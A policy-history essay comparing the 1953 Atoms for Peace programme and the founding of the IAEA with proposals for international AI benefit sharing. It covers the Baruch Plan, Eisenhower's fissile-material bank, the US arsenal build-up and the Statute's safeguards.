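# Atoms for Peace and AI Benefit Sharing: Offering Help to Others in Place of Limits on Oneself

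## What a leader offers when it will not limit itself

Atoms for Peace was a US policy, announced in 1953, of helping other countries with civilian nuclear energy. The United States kept expanding its own nuclear arsenal at the same time. AI benefit sharing is a newer and less defined idea, in which countries or companies with the most capable AI would share some of the gains with countries that lack it. Under some proposals, recipients would agree in return not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

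In its simplest form, the bargain is between a leader, the state with the most advanced version of a powerful technology, and a laggard, which is behind but could still try to catch up. The leader gives help, and in return the laggard promises abstention (it will not develop the dangerous form of the technology). The leader does not offer self-restraint (any limit on its own development, stockpile or use), so its own programme continues as before.

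The leader has an obvious reason to like this bargain, since it gives up some money and know-how and gets fewer rivals. The laggard's reasons are less obvious, because it accepts second place, perhaps permanently, in exchange for goods it might have bought or built anyway. The bargain is possible only because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. This gives the leader something peaceful to share, but sharing it is risky because the recipient could also put it to military use.

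### Instead of restraint, alongside it, or with no strings

Sharing replaces self-restraint if the leader's programme is as large as it would have been without the deal, even when every party keeps its word. If keeping the deal requires the leader to stop or shrink something, sharing accompanies restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives an example of sharing that accompanies restraint. The main purpose of a treaty would be to reduce the risks of AI, and shared AI resources and technology would give states far from the frontier an added reason to sign.

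A leader can also offer aid without conditions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without royalties. If they are right, a leader that demands abstention in return for help is putting a condition on something it already owes. How much it owes is less clear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met, though some of their other arguments, such as the one that where a person is born is a matter of luck, may support sharing beyond that point.

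In practice, leaders share AI's benefits for mixed motives. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define benefit sharing broadly, as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's benefits. They find three reasons for it: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' technological independence, and the geopolitical aims of the states that give. The same data centre could serve all three. But if the leader offers help in exchange for a promise of abstention, it must be able to withdraw that help when a recipient breaks the promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the same threat of withdrawal to force weaker ones into unrelated concessions.

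### The nuclear facts

Bombs need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the useful isotope, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, and weapons normally use around 90 per cent. Uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched.

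These percentages are a misleading measure of effort. A plant that has enriched natural uranium into ordinary reactor fuel has done roughly 70 per cent of the work needed to make weapons material, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. At 20 per cent enrichment, it has done about 90 per cent of the work, because most of the unwanted U-238 has been removed by then.

Reactors produce plutonium whether or not their owners want it. An atom of U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and becomes U-239, which decays through neptunium into plutonium-239 within days. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a 40-megawatt reactor running for 250 days makes about 10 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote and monitor civilian nuclear energy, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough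 for one bomb.

A bomb-maker cannot use that plutonium while it is inside intensely radioactive used fuel. In reprocessing, workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel, a country can give a civilian reason for building a reprocessing plant without admitting to any other purpose.

Research reactors are small reactors that produce neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, and they usually generate no electricity. They are the natural gift to a country starting a nuclear programme, but many ran on highly enriched uranium, so their fresh fuel was itself potential bomb material. Some of the larger ones also make plutonium fast enough to be useful for weapons, and working with any of them teaches people to handle radioactive material. Safeguards are the check on these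 risks. They use accounting and inspections to test whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

### The AI facts

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. For a frontier model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Such computing power is called compute. Running the finished model also takes compute, but a single answer needs only a minute fraction of what training did. Many chips can do either job, so a recipient given chips for running models might also use them for training.

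Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without permission, retrain it (to remove its safeguards, for instance) and pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Most companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might trade for other states' cooperation, a provider can then monitor requests, filter answers, slow or cut off the service, and offer a model one to three generations behind its best.

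Dennis and colleagues divide what a leader could share into three categories. The first is resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and expertise. The second is access to finished systems, through an API or openly released weights. The third is money.

### The Baruch Plan

The first American offer, in 1946, would have ended the American bomb programme. It began with a report that winter, overseen by Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of its main authors. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the group thought inspection alone would never be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's fissionable raw material and carry out every dangerous activity itself.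 Countries could run their own power plants on "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such material is technically impossible, though people believed in it at the time.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed US delegate, presented a stricter version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority control or own all dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest, and promote peaceful uses, including research reactors and radioactive tracers. Violators would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

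| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Survey and control of uranium and thorium everywhere | Treaty against making or using atomic weapons |
| Next | Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages, with penalties in force | States destroy existing bombs within three months |
| Last | United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its know-how | Supervision and sanctions |
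| Veto | No protection for violators | Stays in place |

Both plans bound the leader, but they differed on who had to trust whom, and for how long. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that if the scheme collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position" in atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch version a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint. The Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and the plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

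The American worry also had some basis. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes the position of Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime science. Bush argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would have left the Soviet Union the stronger power.

In December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

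The dispute over why the Baruch Plan failed is partly about fairness. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not consider any plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. That may well be true in general, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it. As the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons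 to fail and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They also warn that this is a single case, so it cannot show that a leader will never accept limits.

In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) describes Atoms for Peace as a modified successor to the Baruch Plan. Atoms for Peace kept the international agency and the promotion of peaceful uses but dropped the leader's promise to give up its bombs.

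### Five conditions

Without the leader's promise to limit itself, something else has to make the arrangement safe and worth keeping. Sharing could replace self-restraint if five conditions held, and evidence can help show whether each one does.

1. Does the danger come mainly from additional holders of the technology, rather than from the leader? If so, abstention removes most of it and limits on the leader would add little. If the leader's own weapons or systems are the likelier cause of a catastrophe, through war, accident or loss of control, then a bargain that everyone keeps perfectly still leaves the worst risk where it was. The planners of 1946 wanted no nation at all to own atomic weapons. With AI there is the further worry that a single holder might gain too much power over everyone else.

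2. How hard is it to turn the shared goods to the forbidden use? Wu quotes a UN scientific committee that found in 1946 that most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy are also steps towards a bomb. Baruch put times on it. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months. He also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as science advanced, so a gift that is safe when the leader makes it may not stay safe.

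3. Do recipients prefer the goods to a capability of their own? A leader can supply electricity or medical software. It cannot so easily supply prestige, independence or the power to deter an attack. *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance between giver and receiver about where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it, and suggests that a state asked to abandon an advanced AI programme may hold out for power. A leader that agrees to this has begun to limit itself after all, by another route.

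4. Will the leader keep delivering? The ability to cut off supply gives the leader a hold over cheats, and it gives honest recipients a reason to doubt the offer. They may have let their own programmes lapse, and rebuilding takes years. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises a harsher possibility, in which a leader far enough ahead in AI could break nearly any promise at little cost. Laggards who see that coming may refuse to sign even a deal they would otherwise want.

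5. Can anyone check the abstention? Inspectors have to find a violation sooner than the violator can finish the job, so the answer to the second question sets the deadline for this one. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trap here: inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may show it exactly where to strike the other, which was a Soviet fear in 1946. When the leader accepts no limits of its own, only the laggard has to open its doors. For AI it also matters whether a forbidden training run leaves traces that outsiders can find, as a reactor or a bomb test does.

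## Eisenhower's 1953 speech and the arsenal behind it

### From a call for candour to a speech

The United States kept defending the Baruch Plan even after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In April 1952 President Truman appointed a panel of consultants, chaired by Oppenheimer, to recommend a new approach. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of critical lecture notes, quotes the panel's report of January 1953. The panel feared a "knockout blow", a surprise attack big enough to ruin a country for good. It no longer hoped to abolish every bomb, but it wanted stockpiles and bomber fleets small enough that neither side could deliver such a blow.

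Nobody knew how many bombs that would take. NSC 68, an American strategy paper of 1950, put the number at 200, assuming that the Soviet Union would aim at the top 100 American cities and that half its bombs would not arrive. It projected that the Soviets would have 200 by the middle of 1954. The panel thought the number might be anywhere from 600 to 15,000, partly because nobody could say how many bombers American air defences would stop. A government that misjudged the number might start a war to stop its rival from reaching it when the rival already had. The panel therefore urged the next president to tell both the Soviets and the American public more about the arms race. It added that the Soviets would reject any controls that needed intrusive inspection, as they had in 1946.

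Oppenheimer briefed the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, and made part of the case in public that July. *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953) described how cooperative attempts at control had failed and how hard it was to negotiate with a secretive and hostile government. Eisenhower ordered a series of frank speeches under the name Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a former magazine publisher who advised him on psychological warfare, ran the project with help from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Jackson and others found the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never gave the speeches.

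On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as its first. Around this time, Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs, he "hit upon the idea" of having the United States and the Soviet Union donate nuclear material to a common fund for peaceful purposes. Hall reprints his account in *The Agency Loses Its Initiator*. In September Eisenhower mentioned the idea to Robert Cutler, his national security assistant. Within minutes Cutler was writing to Strauss to ask whether each side might turn over "X kilograms of fissionable material" to the United Nations.

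According to an archive summary of his 17 September reply, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953), Strauss thought the idea deserved study but was impractical for the moment because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. He worked on it anyway, meeting Jackson for breakfast so often that the project took the code name "Wheaties". In early December, Eisenhower showed the draft to Winston Churchill in Bermuda and changed two phrases that the British found belligerent. The last revisions ran so late on 8 December that Eisenhower's plane circled New York for half an hour while his secretary finished typing.

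### How the bank would have worked

The speech kept some of that candour. In his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), as reproduced by the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower said that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests. He said its stockpile was growing daily and already held many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War combined. He also admitted that this lead offered limited protection, because other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn to make nuclear weapons, and having more weapons would not prevent the damage from a surprise attack.

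He then proposed a bank of nuclear material. The "governments principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would make ongoing contributions of natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. They would settle the ratio of contributions in private, and none had to give more than "elementary prudence" allowed. Eisenhower expected the early contributions to be small.

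The agency would store and guard the material. Strauss had suggested diluting the uranium in liquid, so that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb. The agency would also decide who received the material, and its experts would use it in farming and medicine, and especially to generate electricity for "power-starved areas of the world".

The bank placed no limit on how much fissile material a contributor produced or how many weapons it built. Eisenhower did not ask recipients to promise not to build weapons either. He presented the lack of worldwide inspection as an advantage, because the powers could begin without the quarrels it caused. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account prepared for a 1956 conference, acknowledges that he never explicitly mentioned safeguards but says the need for them was implicit in his speech.

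American officials gave more detail in early 1954, describing an agency with its own stores, laboratories to check incoming material, and possibly plants for making fuel and processing it chemically. A State Department record of the period confirms that the agency would have had the right to inspect the material it handed out. Inspectors would therefore have checked the material in the countries that received it, but not the weapons plants of the countries that supplied it.

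### Why equal gifts would have been unequal

One of Eisenhower's four stated aims was to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". According to lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101, he reasoned that the United States could give generously and stay ahead because it had far more fissile material and plants than the Soviet Union, which would have to part with material it needed for a knockout blow. The State Department record shows that Washington wanted the Soviet contribution to match its own in value, although the two countries could give different materials.

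To check the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose the United States starts with enough material for 1,000 fission bombs and the Soviet Union with enough for 200.

| | United States | Soviet Union | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gift | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Each gives 100 | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| United States gives 300, Soviet Union gives 100 | 700 | 100 | 7 to 1 |
| Each gives a tenth of its stock | 900 | 180 | 5 to 1 |

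An equal gift from each country takes a tenth of the American stock and half of the Soviet one. The United States could give three times as much as the Soviet Union and still increase its relative advantage. The leader's advantage grows whenever it gives up a smaller fraction of its stock than the other side does. Only proportional gifts would leave the balance unchanged, and the United States was not asking for those.

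But the panel worried about when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs, not about ratios, and that date depends on production as well as stocks. If *S* is the Soviet stock, *p* its yearly production, *c* its yearly contribution and *T* the amount needed for a knockout, the Soviet Union reaches *T* in (*T* − *S*) / (*p* − *c*) years. Suppose it has 200 units, makes 100 a year and needs 600, the panel's lower figure. Without the bank it takes four years. If it contributes 20 units a year, it takes five. It would have to contribute all 100 units it makes each year to never reach 600.

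So a small bank would have delayed the build-up slightly, and only a very large one could have stopped it. Robert Bowie, the State Department's director of policy planning, saw this within three weeks of the speech. In *Atomic Control Plan* (Bowie, 1953), he wrote that the bank need not affect production at all and might hold only a very small part of what the states had. To that extent, he noted, it would do nothing about the danger from continuing output, known or secret.

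Strauss had raised another problem before the speech. Hydrogen bombs need less fissile material for the same explosive power, so better designs would lower *T*. If they halved it to 300 units, contributing 20 a year to the bank would delay the Soviet Union from reaching the threshold by three months, from twelve months to fifteen.

The threshold may have been the wrong one anyway. A Soviet planner who wanted to win a war would have aimed first at the roughly 30 bases of the American bomber force. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, calculated that as few as 50 bombs might destroy two-thirds of that force. NuclearPolicy101 concludes that the Soviet Union already had enough bombs to defeat the United States when Eisenhower spoke. That is a worst case, since it assumes that the American bombers would have no time to take off. Still, in September 1952 a tornado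 damaged more than 80 bombers at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, none of which had taken off despite nearly two hours' warning.

### What the United States kept building

The American stockpile grew sixteenfold in seven years, from 1,169 warheads in 1953 to 18,638 in 1960, according to official figures that the Department of Energy declassified in 1993. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, gives higher unofficial estimates for those years, 1,436 and 20,434, but shows much the same trend. The official figures imply an average gain of about 2,500 warheads a year, or almost seven a day. Actual production was higher because the armed services were also retiring older weapons. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Pentagon's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

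This growth followed from Eisenhower's defence policy, known as the New Look. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, he believed very large military budgets would weaken the economy, so he relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. In the week after the speech, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the armed forces would have more air power and atomic weapons and fewer men. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Log Jam Breaking?* (1954) reported that commanders could now plan to use atomic weapons in any engagement, large or small. Radford said such weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the forces, the same words Eisenhower had used at the United Nations.

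Limiting the arsenal would therefore have forced the United States to pay for more soldiers or accept a weaker defence, much the same difficulty that Vannevar Bush had seen in 1946. It could, however, spare the material for the bank. In his State of the Union address on 7 January 1954, Eisenhower presented the atomic proposals and continued military strength as parts of one policy, and said that strength would put the country in a better position to negotiate.

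Fear of the Soviet Union was only one cause of the build-up. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, also blames rivalry between the armed services, faith in technical superiority, and an idea of deterrence so loose that it could justify almost any weapon. In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin told Congress that the Army required 151,000 nuclear weapons. He estimated that a field army might use 423 in one day of intense combat. Norris regards all such requirements as arbitrary. If he is right, a somewhat smaller Soviet stockpile might not have reduced the American one by much.

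### The Soviet objections

Moscow's first official answer was milder than Soviet press coverage. On 21 December 1953 the Soviet government agreed to talks on the understanding that they would also cover a pledge by all parties never to use nuclear weapons. The American columnist Walter Lippmann saw a real shift in this, because the Soviets had previously demanded a ban on making and owning the weapons too. According to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953), Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, took the answer as acceptance of an agency, with details to follow. In London, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1953) complained that the point of the proposal was to avoid disarmament and that the Soviets seemed to be misunderstanding this on purpose.

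Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov exchanged notes in early 1954. Molotov wanted the pledge to include Communist China, and Dulles refused to treat China as a power with any special responsibility for peace. On 19 March the Americans sent their outline of the agency. Molotov replied in Geneva on 27 April with a note that hardly mentioned it. The note, translated in the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954), rejected the bank on three grounds.

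The Soviets argued that if states gave only a small part of their material to the bank, they would keep making most of it into bombs. Production was rising so fast that the gifts would not reduce the number of new weapons, and they might give the false impression that the arms race was slowing. The bank would not stop anyone from using existing weapons either. The Soviets also pointed out that power stations would produce bomb material as they generated electricity, so spreading reactors would add to the world's supply, with no limit on how much individual countries or the agency produced.

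Bowie had privately made the first of these points in December. He had also seen the danger from power stations and listed what might limit it: the cost of reactors, their design, the recipient's lack of plants to process used fuel, and its dependence on the electricity. NuclearPolicy101 claims that Eisenhower and Strauss never considered that plutonium might be diverted from the reactors they wanted to promote. That may be true of them, but the State Department knew of the risk four months before the Soviets raised it.

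In its replies of May and July 1954, the United States did not dispute the physics. According to the State Department history, it said that ways could be found to stop countries diverting material from reactors, and that some peaceful uses did not involve weapons material. It added that the proposal had never been meant to control weapons, but was a modest start in one area that might improve the atmosphere for disarmament later. It argued that a ban on using nuclear weapons would be only a promise, and that an aggressor might attack in the hope that his victim would hesitate to break it. The United States was ready to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

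Each government's proposal favoured its own side. The bank would have increased the American advantage in fissile material. A ban on use would have taken away what Dulles called the free nations' strongest defence, while the Soviet Union kept its large army. CIA analysts thought Moscow wanted to make it politically difficult for the United States to use nuclear weapons except in retaliation. In November 1954 the Soviets stopped demanding a ban as a condition for discussing peaceful uses and agreed to a joint study of how to prevent diversion from power reactors.

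### Peace offer or propaganda

Historians disagree about what Eisenhower wanted from the speech. In *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (2024), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official responsible for nonproliferation, argues that it was a political gambit. He thinks its main objective was to make the public less afraid of nuclear war by offering a hopeful alternative, even though Eisenhower and his advisers suspected that nuclear power might not be profitable for a decade or more. Oppenheimer, whose panel had started the process, thought the programme's connection to disarmament was sentimental.

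The government's own papers give this reading much support. In *Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*, Norberg (1953), an adviser on the candour project, wanted to answer the Soviet announcement of a hydrogen bomb by drawing attention to American scientific and industrial strength. Eisenhower later called Jackson his principal adviser on "Propaganda", putting the word in quotation marks. The State Department history describes the speech as a "bold imaginative appeal to world opinion" that helped to counter the Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. The offer could succeed as propaganda whatever Moscow did, since a refusal would look bad to the poorer countries that hoped for electricity.

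The historian Thomas Soapes took a more generous view in his 1980 article *A Cold Warrior Seeks Peace*. The lecture notes cite it for a phrase Eisenhower and his staff used about the bank, "Baruch by the backdoor", meaning that it might lead to disarmament without the inspections the Soviets had rejected. Eisenhower's memoirs also support this reading, though he wrote them years later and had reason to present himself as a peacemaker. The better evidence is his 1956 proposal that both countries stop producing fissile material. Unlike the bank, this would have limited production, including in the United States. Dulles told Congress that year that both proposals would help keep the Soviet Union from ever having enough material for "a completely devastating attack".

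The documents fit a mixture of the two motives better than either one alone. But it is hard to call the bank a serious first step towards disarmament. Its effect on the arms race depended almost entirely on the size of Cutler's X, and Eisenhower said in the speech only that it would be small at first. Although he had listed smaller stockpiles among the proposal's aims, by November 1954 his government was telling Moscow that it was not a disarmament plan.

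A memorandum Eisenhower sent to Jackson on 31 December 1953, three weeks after the speech, suggests that he had not made up his mind. According to an archive summary of the memorandum, *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (Eisenhower, 1953), he doubted that total disarmament was realistic because the Soviets would never accept the strict inspection it required. He also asked what would happen to America's position if atomic weapons disappeared. Yet he did not think the American lead should settle the matter, since the weapons might favour whichever country was willing to strike first. He asked Jackson to arrange a meeting with Dulles, Strauss and the Secretary of Defense to discuss it.

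## How the IAEA was founded, 1954 to 1957

### Eight governments and a draft

After Moscow rejected the bank in April 1954, the United States prepared to found the agency without the Soviet Union. This weakened the case for a bank, because without Soviet deposits, American deposits would only have reduced American stocks. On 5 November, Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the agency might work better as a clearing house. It would connect countries that wanted nuclear help with countries that could supply it, and would not take custody of fissile material.

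Britain produced a first draft statute that December, and early in 1955 eight governments began revising it in Washington. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* lists them as the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Most were included because of their uranium. According to the State Department history, American officials knew the group would look bad at the United Nations, since it had no Latin American member and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. They didn't add more members because eight was already a large group for drafting.

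Under their draft, the only obligation that came with membership was to pay a share of the agency's running costs. A member had to accept inspection only if it took the agency's help, and it could go on trading nuclear goods without involving the agency.

### Why the Soviet Union joined

On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to take part and offered the agency 50 kilograms of U-235 in low-enriched form. At first it wanted a weak agency that gave advice and left each recipient responsible for its own material. By 1 October it was asking for one that held fissile material and sent out its own inspectors. The State Department called this a radical change. It thought the reason might be a meeting in Geneva that August, where experts from six countries had discussed how to detect diversion. But Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation there, had noticed no particular Soviet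 enthusiasm for inspection.

According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. Moscow also had much less reason to stay out once Washington showed it would go ahead regardless.

Joining required very little of the Soviet Union, because the draft did not limit anyone's weapons. The negotiators also accepted a Soviet suggestion that the agency report matters of international security to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Baruch had tried to rule out such a veto in 1946. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant feature of the talks was that they succeeded. They could succeed partly because nobody was asking either superpower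 to give anything up.

### Who would sit on the Board

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight governments, and the twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The original eight had argued most about the Board of Governors, which would run the agency. They had considered weighting votes by each country's contribution, but experts advised that the contributions would be too hard to value. All eight also wanted permanent seats.

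The Indian delegation resolved the impasse with a formula that named no countries. It divided the world into eight regions and gave lasting seats to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", counting uranium production as part of that technology.

| Seats | How a country qualified | Countries the negotiators had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Most advanced in the world | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
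| 5 | Most advanced in a region with none of the top five | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| 2 | Uranium producers taking turns | Belgium and Portugal; Czechoslovakia and Poland |
| 1 | Supplier of technical assistance | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in rotation |
| 10 | Election by all members for two years | Open, with seven tied to particular regions |

These seats mattered because the Board would approve projects, appoint inspectors and decide whether a country had broken its promises. The General Conference, in which every member had a vote, could send back the Board's budget but not rewrite it. Fischer points out that the formula was based on advanced atomic technology without specifying that it be peaceful, so a state with a large weapons programme and no civilian one could in theory have qualified for a permanent seat.

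### India's case against inspection

Gerard Smith, who had to brief Dulles on diversion, later admitted that the best answer the Americans had for Moscow in 1954 was that "ways could be found". Two years later, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission were still unsure. One task force estimated that a single moderate-sized chemical plant, probably a reprocessing plant, would need 40 full-time inspectors. Scientists considered "spiking" nuclear material with gamma-ray emitters to make it easier to track, but this proved unworkable. John Hall, the commission's head of international activities, asked whether the United States should drop Atoms for Peace, but decided it should not because suppliers who worried less about diversion would take the country's place.

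The Americans therefore came to the 1956 talks with much more detailed inspection rules, taken from the agreements they were already signing with individual countries. India led the opposition to these rules. Inspectors would go where the agency's help went, and the countries with nuclear weapons did not need help. At the final conference in New York, several developing countries compared the arrangement to colonialism. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, adds that vagueness about how inspection would work encouraged these countries to see inspection as a way for the great powers to restrict access to nuclear technology.

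Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, also opposed safeguards on natural uranium because countries with their own deposits would escape them. He opposed extending safeguards to each new generation of material made from the last, because a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors. And he objected to a rule requiring countries to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency, which he said would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate any country that accepted its help.

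Bhabha was right that the burden was unequal, but under his remedies inspectors could not have followed natural uranium or the plutonium made from it, and so would have missed the material that mattered most. India also had a practical interest in exempting natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor. France backed India on this point, partly because it resented American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb.

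Most of the American rules survived. India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement", and French and Swiss delegates found a compromise on plutonium. Under the final text, a country may keep the plutonium it needs for research and for reactors that exist or are under construction. It must deposit the rest with the agency, which has to return it promptly when the country needs it for the same purposes.

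The conference, which 82 states attended, approved the Statute on 23 October 1956. It came into force on 29 July 1957, by which time 26 states had ratified it.

### What the Statute required

Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, calls promotion and control contradictory, because success in one tended to hurt the other. Roehrlich, by contrast, argues that this double mandate was pivotal in winning the agency legitimacy and acceptance, according to the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*. A historian writing in RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-24*, on her book, sees no paradox, only an obvious step towards governing nuclear technology worldwide.

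Both views can be right. Promotion did make control harder, because each new reactor gave inspectors more to watch. But the countries that inspectors most needed to visit had little reason to let them in unless they got something in return.

Safeguards could begin in three ways. The agency applied them to anything it supplied or arranged. It could also apply them to a deal between other countries if the parties asked, or to any of a state's own activities if that state asked. Thailand proposed adding this last provision in New York, evidently with American prompting. Some delegates thought the provision naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection, but it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

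Suppose a country has three reactors. It got one through the agency, bought another from the United States and built the last itself. The country must give inspectors access to the reactor it got through the agency. They can visit the American one if the parties to that sale ask them to, and the home-built one only if the country invites them.

Where safeguards did apply, the agency's powers were broad on paper:

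- It could examine the design of a plant before approving it, and demand operating records and reports.
- It had to approve the method of any reprocessing.
- Its inspectors could go "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for the material, though the host country could send officials along.

An inspector who found a breach reported it to the Director General, who passed it to the Board. The Board then called on the country to correct the breach and informed all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country did not comply within a reasonable time, the Board could cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference could also suspend a persistent violator from the privileges of membership. A member that withdrew from the agency remained bound by its existing project agreements. But the agency could not take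 material back by force or undo training already given.

The recipient promised only that it would not use the agency's help for military purposes. It could still pursue a bomb with other material in another building.

The suppliers promised even less under Article IX, which let members offer "such quantities of special fissionable materials as they deem advisable" and keep the materials in their own stores. The agency had to act in line with United Nations policies on disarmament, but no member had to disarm, slow production or admit inspectors to a weapons plant. The agency had no right to refuse fissile material that a country offered, which was one remaining trace of Eisenhower's original idea.

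### The direct route

By the time the agency opened, the United States could already supply reactors through its own cooperation agreements with other countries. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which greatly loosened the secrecy law of 1946 and gave Atoms for Peace a legal basis. Turkey signed the first agreement under the new act in May 1955. In *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*, Eisenhower (1956) reported agreements with 37 countries and negotiations with 14 more. By the end of 1959, the United States had agreements with 42 countries.

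These agreements carried American safeguards, and most of them provided for the IAEA to take the safeguards over eventually. The Soviet Union competed by offering its own reactors and had reached 26 agreements by 1968. It sent no inspectors, but it required recipients to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. Returning the fuel may have been a better protection than it looks, because the plutonium in it went back too, but nobody outside could check that recipients complied.

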